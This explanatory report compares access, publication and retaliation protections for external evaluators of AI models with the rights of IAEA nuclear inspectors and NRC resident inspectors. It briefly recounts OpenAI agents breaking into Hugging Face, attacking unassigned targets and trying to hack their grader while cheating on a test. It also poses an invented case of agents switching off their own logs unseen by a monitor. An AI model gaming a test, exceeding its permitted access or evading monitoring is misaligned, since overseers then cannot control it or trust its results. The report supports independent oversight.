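# Access rights and protections for external evaluators of AI models

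## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and what they depend on

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company who examine its models, the protections around them, or how the company manages risk. Some put test questions to a model before its release, for instance to learn whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen. Others read internal records and interview staff after an AI system has done something its developers did not intend. Most of this work concerns the few firms that build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

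The companies also test their own models and publish long reports on the results. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). An outside evaluator could choose differently, but an unreleased model sits on the company's computers, the records of its training are trade secrets, and the staff who understand it owe their employer confidentiality. An evaluator therefore needs the company to agree to the terms of any access, and the company can usually decline to renew them.

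### The kinds of evaluator

The best-known evaluators are small research organisations, mostly nonprofits, that work by agreement with AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own and investigates incidents. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio focuses on biological risk. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR took no payment for its recent assessment of whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

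METR says it accepts no funding from frontier companies, although it said earlier that some of them had given it computing credits for research. Personal ties are harder to avoid in a field this small. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had just left to join METR, and that a lead investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to someone who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended.

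Some external evaluators are commercial firms, which have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning an external evaluator that works inside the company for a period with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic pays for the work directly and, according to Tom's Guide, already ran a joint business group with Accenture. The contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit matters such as how often a model writes insecure software.

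Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded, so no AI company can cut their budget. However, the British government set up its institute without a statutory power to require a company to hand over a model, so the institute has had to ask for access, much as a nonprofit does.

Other researchers test released models uninvited, through ordinary accounts. They need no permission to start, and no company edits what they write, but they risk losing their accounts and sometimes being sued. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal to protect these researchers, describes companies that suspend them with little explanation and no formal appeal. The threat of suspension alone can deter researchers, because they often use the same account for other work.

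### Access, publication and protection from retaliation

All of these evaluators need access to the models, records, tools and people that their question requires. Someone testing whether a released chatbot gives dangerous medical advice needs only a chat window. To find out whether training taught a model to cheat, an evaluator needs the training data and probably access to the engineers.

External evaluators also need to be able to publish their findings and tell readers what they could not check. A contract can give the company publication approval, which is the right to block all or part of a report. Redaction is milder because the company removes only specified confidential information and the rest is published.

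External evaluators also need protection from retaliation, which means penalizing an evaluator, or an employee who helped one, for what that person found or said. A lawsuit is the most obvious form, but a dismissal or the quiet ending of a contract can have the same effect.

Access, the right to publish and protection from retaliation can't substitute for one another. In an invented case, a four-person nonprofit called Harrow agrees to check whether a company's monitoring software notices when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) switch off their own logs. Harrow has a firm right to publish and a promise that nobody will punish it, but the company supplies only a sample of logs that its own staff picked. Harrow finds nothing wrong and freely tells the public so, but its report covers only that sample.

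Suppose instead that Harrow sees every log and finds forty cases the monitor missed. If the company has the right to block publication and uses it, nobody outside learns of the forty cases, and the company gives up nothing by promising not to punish Harrow. Or suppose Harrow has the logs and the right to publish, but no protection from punishment. The agreement runs for four months, and the company alone decides whether there will be another. Two engineers who could explain the forty cases decline to talk because they might lose their jobs. Harrow's director, with the next model and agreement in mind, moves the finding to an appendix and softens the wording. Harrow ends up with less access and a weaker report, though the company has not broken the contract.

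### From informal pilots to public pledges

Early external evaluators had almost no formal rights or protections. In pilots that became public in 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. METR wrote on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that these were informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits as some readers had assumed. It said that all of the work was done under confidentiality agreements and that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. No one had formally committed to considering the results when deciding whether to release a model.

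The testers' access was also limited. According to OpenAI's documentation, which METR quoted, they had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen task) to see what it might then do. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the risks would require both the final version and fine-tuning. METR deserves some credit for saying publicly that its work fell short of oversight, since a looser description would have made everyone involved look better.

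For three years, mostly specialists discussed the subject. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, went into OpenAI to investigate. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Reuters reported in October 2026 that they also acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This is a real example of the pressure on Harrow's director. It does not mean that they hid anything, and they said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed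 nothing important to their conclusions.

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons to slow AI development. The first step of his plan was for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.

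Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's pledge, evaluators would have a desk, a badge, company computers, direct access to employees and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could not strike out a finding merely because it was unfavourable. It could strike out material that was sensitive for security, legal or business reasons, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). "Business reasons" is broad, and anyone drafting a contract from this pledge would want to narrow it.

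Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* dates the promise to the same day, 12 September. The promise included no terms. Later that month, OpenAI set out principles that offered access in proportion to the question and within legal, security and intellectual-property limits, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the agreements that followed in November as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

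### The open letter

Evaluators answered the pledges within a week. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter under the title *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It carried just over 100 names at first and, by Reuters' count in October, more than 200. Among them are the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and all signed in a personal capacity. They want every frontier company to embed evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions as the least that would make the results credible:

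1. Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several evaluation organisations across a range of priority risk areas, each with deep technical expertise. They should allow and encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.
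3. Evaluators should be open about how they worked and what they found, what access they had, and the other terms on which the evaluation took place. Companies should limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements, and should allow "prompt and unfiltered communication" with their boards and other privileged oversight bodies. They should also allow public release of findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process. Redaction may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.
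4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, discovering information or drawing unflattering conclusions. This includes reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
5. Evaluators should have access "equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees", except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should have the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk candidly and one-to-one with relevant employees.

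The fourth condition is the most novel. Neither Amodei's outline of his first step nor Altman's post mentions retaliation, and no single company can credibly promise that funding will survive a bad report, since that company would be the one with a reason to cut it. Faculty, whose parent has other business with Anthropic, is already a hard case for the first condition.

Critics have questioned whether the forum itself meets this condition. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found that the same people sit on the boards of several member organisations, that their leaders include former industry staff, and that many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk. This is a fair challenge, and the forum's rules only partly meet it. Their specific bans cover ownership, commercial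 ties and contingent pay, while shared donors and past employers fall under a vaguer duty to disclose and mitigate. Bak-Coleman does not point to any case where these ties biased an evaluation's findings. Still, people judging an evaluation have reason to ask about the evaluators' donors and former jobs as well as their contracts.

The signatories did not regard their list as complete. They want such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and offer AEF-1 as one model. AEF-1 is a written standard for evaluation terms that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. Enforcement is difficult because the forum cannot compel any company to comply.

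### What state authority adds

An agreement binds only the parties who sign it, and only while it runs. If a company breaks the agreement, the evaluator can complain publicly or sue, but a small nonprofit may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Even a company that signs in good faith has usually chosen its evaluator and had a say in which questions, models, records and people the evaluation may cover. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the effect to Reuters, saying that evaluators have privileged access, "but whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost."

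State authority means that a company must by law admit an inspector, whether or not it agreed to the visit, and faces a penalty if it refuses. The company also cannot withdraw the inspector's standing. Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. But a bank cannot remove a supervisor whose report it dislikes, because the regulator made the appointment, and it risks its licence if it refuses entry. An evaluator at Anthropic relies on access that Anthropic grants and can withdraw. Bak-Coleman sees another model behind the idea, the resident inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants, but they too have state authority that an evaluator at Anthropic lacks.

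The British institute's position shows that government involvement does not by itself supply this authority. A public promise to a president does not supply it either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but leaves open how it should work. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures were good but rested "only" on goodwill, which was not enough.

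Amodei has come to a similar position. His September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Such a law would make a voluntary commitment mandatory. Its drafters would also have to settle questions that each company now negotiates for itself, including who appoints the evaluators and what a company may lawfully withhold from them.

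## How international nuclear inspectors get in, report and are protected

International nuclear inspectors have worked for decades under written rules on who appoints them and what a host government may withhold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body with close ties to the United Nations, sends them to check that governments do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It calls these inspections, and the accounting behind them, safeguards. IAEA inspectors have legal rights that no evaluator at an AI company has. But most of these rights bind a government only if it has consented to them, and a determined government can still keep inspectors out.

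### The law behind an inspection

Article XII of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material. This right applies only to the IAEA's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties ask the agency to apply safeguards, so joining the IAEA does not by itself open a country's plants to inspectors.

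For most countries, the duty to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a 1968 treaty under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The safeguards must cover all nuclear material in each of these states' peaceful activities, and each state signs an agreement with the IAEA on how they will work. The IAEA published the model for these agreements in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Iran's version, the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, entered into force on 15 May 1974. An agreement on this model lasts as long as the state remains in the NPT, so a government cannot end it by leaving the IAEA.

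The model agreement deals mainly with material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a programme to get better at finding undeclared material. The agency's existing authority covered some of the new methods, such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery, but it needed new authority to see the rest of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste.

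That authority came with the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in May 1997. States choose whether to conclude a protocol, but it binds them once it is in force. By the IAEA's count, 141 states had one in force on 31 March 2023.

All of these are promises by governments, but a private company may own the plant, so national law binds the company. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.42 Inspections* requires a licensed operator that has received notice to let the IAEA inspect its installation at all reasonable times. The commission's own resident inspectors work under separate powers.

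### Who may inspect

A state can reject individual inspectors. Under paragraph 85 of the model agreement, the IAEA's Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. Under paragraph 9, the state may also object to an inspector at any time after accepting them, and the IAEA must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, which represents 35 governments.

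The Additional Protocol makes it slightly harder for a state to refuse an inspector. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998) is the version that thirteen European Union states signed, and it follows the model protocol closely. Under Article 11, an official whom the Board has approved becomes an inspector for the state unless the state objects within three months. Under the older procedure, a government could delay an appointment by not answering.

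Visas can also delay inspectors. The model agreement requires only that states issue them "as quickly as possible", but Article 12 of the protocol requires states to issue any necessary visa within one month of a request. The visa must allow multiple entries where required and last at least a year, so that inspectors do not have to apply before each visit.

Governments that support inspections use these controls too. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* bars inspectors who are nationals of any country the Secretary of State has designated as a sponsor of terrorism, and requires American officials to accompany inspectors throughout their visits. Hosts have good reason to worry about spies, and a veto over individual inspectors is a simple safeguard, but a government can also use it to remove the people who know its plants best.

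### Routine inspections

When an agreement is new, inspectors make ad hoc inspections to check the state's first declaration of its nuclear material. They may go anywhere that material is present according to the declaration or an inspection connected with it. Later, they make routine inspections, comparing the state's reports with the plant's records and verifying the material's location, quantity and composition.

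During routine inspections, inspectors have a right of access only to the plant's records and its "strategic points". These locations are chosen when the IAEA examines the plant's design, and together they provide the information inspectors need under normal conditions. A strategic point might be the place where operators weigh incoming uranium, or the door to a storage area.

At the strategic points, inspectors can make their own measurements, check that the plant's instruments are accurate and obtain duplicates of samples. They can also use cameras and, where the state has agreed, fix seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, so if they need a container moved, they have to ask the operator. The state may send escorts, as long as they do not delay or impede the inspectors' work.

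The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other facilities. (Enriching uranium raises its share of the type that sustains a chain reaction.) The notice names the inspectors and the places they will visit. Paragraph 84 also lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. It should still tell the state, where practicable, the general periods when it expects to carry them out.

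### How much inspection a plant can expect

The IAEA's model agreement limits the amount of routine inspection each year. The formulas in paragraph 80 use person-days ("man-days" in the original). A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 person-days make a person-year.

| Kind of facility | Maximum person-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
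| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E |

*E* is the amount of nuclear material that the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment.

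Take an imaginary factory that turns 500 tonnes of uranium a year into reactor fuel, at an enrichment of 4%. The square of 0.04 is 0.0016, and 500,000 kilograms multiplied by 0.0016 gives 800 effective kilograms. Because the enrichment is below 5%, the last formula in the table applies:

100 + (0.4 × 800) = 420 person-days a year

If inspectors always come in pairs, they can spend 210 days a year at the factory.

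A plant with only 400 kilograms of plutonium would have a higher limit of 600 person-days (30 × √400). With 100 kilograms, the formula gives 300, so the minimum of 450 applies instead, as it does for any plant of this kind with less than 225 effective kilograms. Facilities of any type with five effective kilograms or less get at most one routine inspection a year.

These figures are ceilings, and the IAEA must keep inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require. Paragraph 81 lists the factors the IAEA should consider when it sets the actual number. A state can expect fewer visits if it reports promptly and has a reliable accounting system that is independent of the plant's operators. It can also ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on one plant.

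The formulas save both parties from negotiating the limit each year, and they let an inspector ask for 420 days without implying that anyone has cheated. But because the formulas are based on declared material, they cannot account for material that a state has hidden.

### Access beyond the routine

Paragraph 73 of the model agreement lets the IAEA seek a special inspection to check a state's own report of a possible loss of material, or if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. A special inspection may add inspection days beyond the routine number, cover additional places, or both.

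The IAEA decides for itself whether the information is inadequate, but it must consult the state before visiting an undeclared building, and it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, and either side can take an unresolved dispute to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. A party cannot block the panel by refusing to appoint its arbitrator, because after 30 days the other may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

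Arbitration could give a state months to move material. Paragraph 18 therefore lets the Board decide that an action is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it without delay, even if a dispute is under way. This power removes a legal excuse for waiting, but it does not give inspectors a way to enter against the state's will.

The Additional Protocol created a less confrontational route, known as complementary access. It covers three broad groups of places:

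- Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site, and other declared locations such as uranium mines and certain waste stores, to check for undeclared material or activity. They choose these visits selectively, since Article 4 forbids them to verify the state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They can also confirm that a decommissioned facility is out of use.
- They can visit other places that the state has declared, such as research laboratories or factories that make nuclear equipment, to resolve a question or an inconsistency in its declaration.
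- They can ask to visit any other location to take environmental samples, such as soil, water or vegetation. Nuclear work can leave traces that a tidy building does not reveal.

The state must admit inspectors to places on a nuclear site. But if it cannot provide access to a location in the second or third group, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For environmental sampling, these can include access to an adjacent location.

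The IAEA must usually give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, stating its reasons and planned activities. If inspectors are already at a site for certain other inspections and want to see another place there, the notice can be two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise.

When the IAEA has a question, it normally gives the state a chance to answer before requesting access. It can skip that step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. This protects the state from a hasty accusation without letting it delay the visit.

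### Managed access

Article 7 of the protocol provides for managed access, in which the host state and the IAEA arrange an inspection so that inspectors can answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. A state can request managed access to keep weapons-relevant knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. It can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access.

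The article also limits what the host may hide. The arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether someone has processed uranium in a factory hall that also contains a valuable machine of secret design. The host could cover the machine, switch off its screens and lead the inspectors along a marked path. This would meet Article 7, because the inspectors could still measure radiation and wipe dust from the floor for analysis. If the host also forbade them to take the dust, the arrangement would no longer meet Article 7, however much of the room they saw, because they could not answer their question.

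The American version of the protocol is looser. The United States keeps the right to decide when and where managed access applies, and it excludes activities with direct significance for national security (Nuclear Threat Initiative [NTI], 2021). These exceptions do less damage than they would elsewhere, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and the IAEA is not there to detect a secret programme. A host that needs to prove its compliance could not do so credibly on these terms.

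The older model agreement handles documents more simply. A state that regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive can ask the IAEA to examine the drawings on the state's own premises. The IAEA takes no copy away, but the state must keep the drawings available for further examination.

### From a finding to the Security Council

Most inspection findings are accounting figures. Inspectors compare the amount of material recorded in the books with the amount measured in a physical count, and the difference is called "material unaccounted for". If the recorded amount is 812.4 kilograms and the measured amount is 811.9, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The IAEA must also state the limits of accuracy, since half a kilogram may be within the scales' margin of error.

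Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must tell the state about its activities within 60 days of carrying them out. It must report the results of any inquiry into a question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them, and give the state its overall conclusions every year.

More serious findings follow a fixed procedure under Article XII of the Statute. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance and demand the return of material. The IAEA's members can also suspend the state's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote.

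Paragraph 19 of the model agreement allows the Board to make the same reports without proof that a state has diverted material, if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Otherwise, a state could escape a report by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. Before reporting, the Board must still take account of how much assurance the IAEA has and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

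Political decisions can slow the process considerably. IAEA inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran, and the agency spent years asking Iran to explain them. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. It needed another resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, and did not pass it until 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any action in the Security Council.

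Inspectors have a duty to report but no personal right to publish. The Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Paragraph 5 of the model agreement goes further and forbids the IAEA to give what it learns under the agreement to any outside person, organisation or state. The IAEA can give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as its work requires. It can publish summaries of the material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned consent.

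The public therefore learns a good deal indirectly. Diplomats gave reporters the details of the Board's closed-door vote in September. In November the news agency AFP obtained the IAEA's latest report on Iran before the Board had discussed it. The Director General can and often does speak publicly, but an inspector who thinks the Board has played down a finding cannot lawfully publish the evidence.

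### Immunity and pay

Inspectors' legal protection starts with functional immunity, which covers what they say, write or do as part of the job. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), or INFCIRC/9, sets out the details. If an inspector writes that a plant manager falsified a record, the manager cannot sue the inspector in the local courts. The immunity does not cover private acts, so an inspector who damages a neighbour's car at the weekend can still face a claim.

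Section 18 of the agreement adds protections while officials work as inspectors or travel for that purpose. To the extent that the work requires it, nobody may arrest or detain them or seize their personal baggage, and their papers are inviolable. They can send coded messages and use couriers. Their immunity for official words and acts continues after the assignment ends. The Additional Protocol requires the state to protect free communication between inspectors and IAEA offices, including automatic transmissions from monitoring equipment.

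This immunity exists for the IAEA's benefit, not the individual's. The IAEA must waive an official's immunity if it would impede justice and can be waived without harming the IAEA's interests. A state that suspects abuse must first consult the IAEA, and can take an unresolved complaint to the International Court of Justice. If the state wins, it can withhold only the abused privilege, and it must not prevent the IAEA from doing its main work.

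The agreement binds only those IAEA members that accept it, and they can attach reservations. Other states that sign a safeguards agreement must grant enough immunity for inspectors to work effectively.

Under section 27, a host cannot order IAEA officials out of the country for their official activities, but it can withdraw its acceptance of them as inspectors under the safeguards agreement. An inspector may be safe from prosecution for an unwelcome report and still lose the assignment because of it, though the inspector keeps a job at the IAEA.

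The inspected state does not employ or directly pay the inspectors. The Director General appoints them under rules set by the Board. Inspectors may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and IAEA members promise not to influence them. The IAEA funds safeguards from its general budget, to which every member contributes on a common scale modelled on that of the United Nations. A member owes its share whatever the inspectors find, and normally loses its vote if it falls two years behind.

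Under paragraph 15 of the model agreement, the IAEA also pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request. Governments have some financial influence as a group because they approve the budget by a two-thirds majority, but a single state that dislikes a report cannot end the inspectors' funding by cancelling a contract.

### North Korea

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992 and declared a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA's analysis of samples did not match the declaration and suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from plutonium separation. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

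In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the council called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but the inspectors never got the special inspection they had requested.

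The inspectors had used physical evidence to detect a false account, and the IAEA reported it to the highest authority available within two months of the request. But North Korea faced few consequences for its refusal at the time. It left the IAEA in 1994, and later that year agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, under terms based more on this deal than on the original agreement.

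When the bargain collapsed in December 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. A safeguards agreement lasts only as long as a state remains in the NPT, and the NPT lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Other governments can punish a state for leaving, but the inspectors' legal right to enter is hard to sustain after it has left.

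### Iran

Iran has restricted inspections in several ways without leaving the NPT. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016 as part of a nuclear deal with world powers, but never brought it fully into force. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 at the direction of its parliament, after almost three years of American sanctions. Inspectors lost complementary access but kept their rights under the 1974 safeguards agreement.

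In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the IAEA's core group there. They included experts in uranium enrichment, the most sensitive part of Iran's programme. Iran described this as a response to political pressure from the United States and European governments at the Board. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the step but said that Iran had used it in a way that seriously affected inspections. Because individual inspectors needed Iran's consent, it could lawfully weaken inspections without missing a deadline or refusing entry to a site.

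The restrictions of 2025 went much further. On 13 June, the day after the Board's finding of non-compliance, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Iran cited safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

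The two sides announced an agreement in Cairo that September but disagreed at once about what it meant. Grossi said it covered "all facilities and installations". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it "does not create access", according to The New Region's *IAEA chief hails nuclear inspection agreement with Iran* (2025). By November inspectors had returned to several undamaged facilities, including a research reactor in Tehran, but not to the bombed sites. In practice, they now had to request access each time instead of relying on a standing right of entry. An Iranian spokesman said in ABNA's *Grossi* that the new law required the government to decide on each request in coordination with the Supreme National Security Council.

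A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In June Grossi said an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access. Tehran had already indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September but no other facility, according to the IAEA's November report, as covered in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

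The IAEA estimates that before the June 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot check. In its November report, it acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and said that, because Iran had not cooperated, it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted.

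The report proposed gradual, technical steps towards the inspectors' return. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had definitively ended. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) also reports that he suspected the request was really meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

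Iran has some grounds for its concerns about safety and military intelligence, since foreign forces have bombed the places that inspectors want to examine. Paragraph 76 of the model agreement covers such circumstances. If a state concludes that unusual conditions require longer limits on access, the state and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that still let the IAEA do its job, and the Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. The agreement does not allow a state to suspend inspections by itself until a war ends. Iran nonetheless maintains that it has never stopped meeting its obligations.

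Iran has withheld access for more than a year, and its allies on the Security Council can protect it from new penalties, but it has not been able to dismiss the IAEA's staff, cut off their pay or edit their report. The IAEA may report what it cannot verify as well as what it has found, so the missing uranium has stayed on the Board's agenda.

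## How a national nuclear regulator keeps inspectors inside plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. The IAEA needs a government's consent to inspect, but the NRC regulates companies that cannot lawfully run a reactor without its permission. Every operating plant has NRC resident inspectors, who are federal employees and work there each day.

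The NRC's predecessor tried stationing inspectors at a few plants from 1974 to 1976, and the NRC adopted the practice in 1977. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 sped up its expansion. By 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 of them, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

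Resident inspectors read the control room's logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells them to spend at least 50 hours a year at each site late at night, at weekends or on holidays. When they find a safety problem, they tell the plant's operators and their own managers, and the NRC decides whether to penalise the company.

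### Access to the plant

The main rule on access is section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.70). According to the copy in CustomsMobile's *Inspections*, a licence holder must let the NRC inspect its records, premises, activities and nuclear material as far as the law's purposes require. It must give resident inspectors, and other inspectors likely to visit, "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees".

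Inspectors still have to show identification and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. A resident inspector may need a radiation badge to enter some rooms, just as a plant engineer would, but the company cannot add an approval step that applies only to inspectors. The meaning of "unfettered" access came up as early as October 1979, when the company that ran the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote to the NRC after an inspector questioned its access procedures. The NRC took the position that inspectors must be able to enter immediately and without an escort, except in certain areas.

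A power plant must also ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to. Otherwise, a guard at the gate could phone ahead and give the control room time to prepare.

The company must also provide a rent-free office with heating, lighting and cleaning. The NRC suggests about 250 square feet (23 square metres) at a site with one reactor, and supplies its own furniture and communication equipment. The office must be convenient to the plant, and nobody outside should be able to see or hear what happens inside, so that workers can visit the inspector without a supervisor overhearing.

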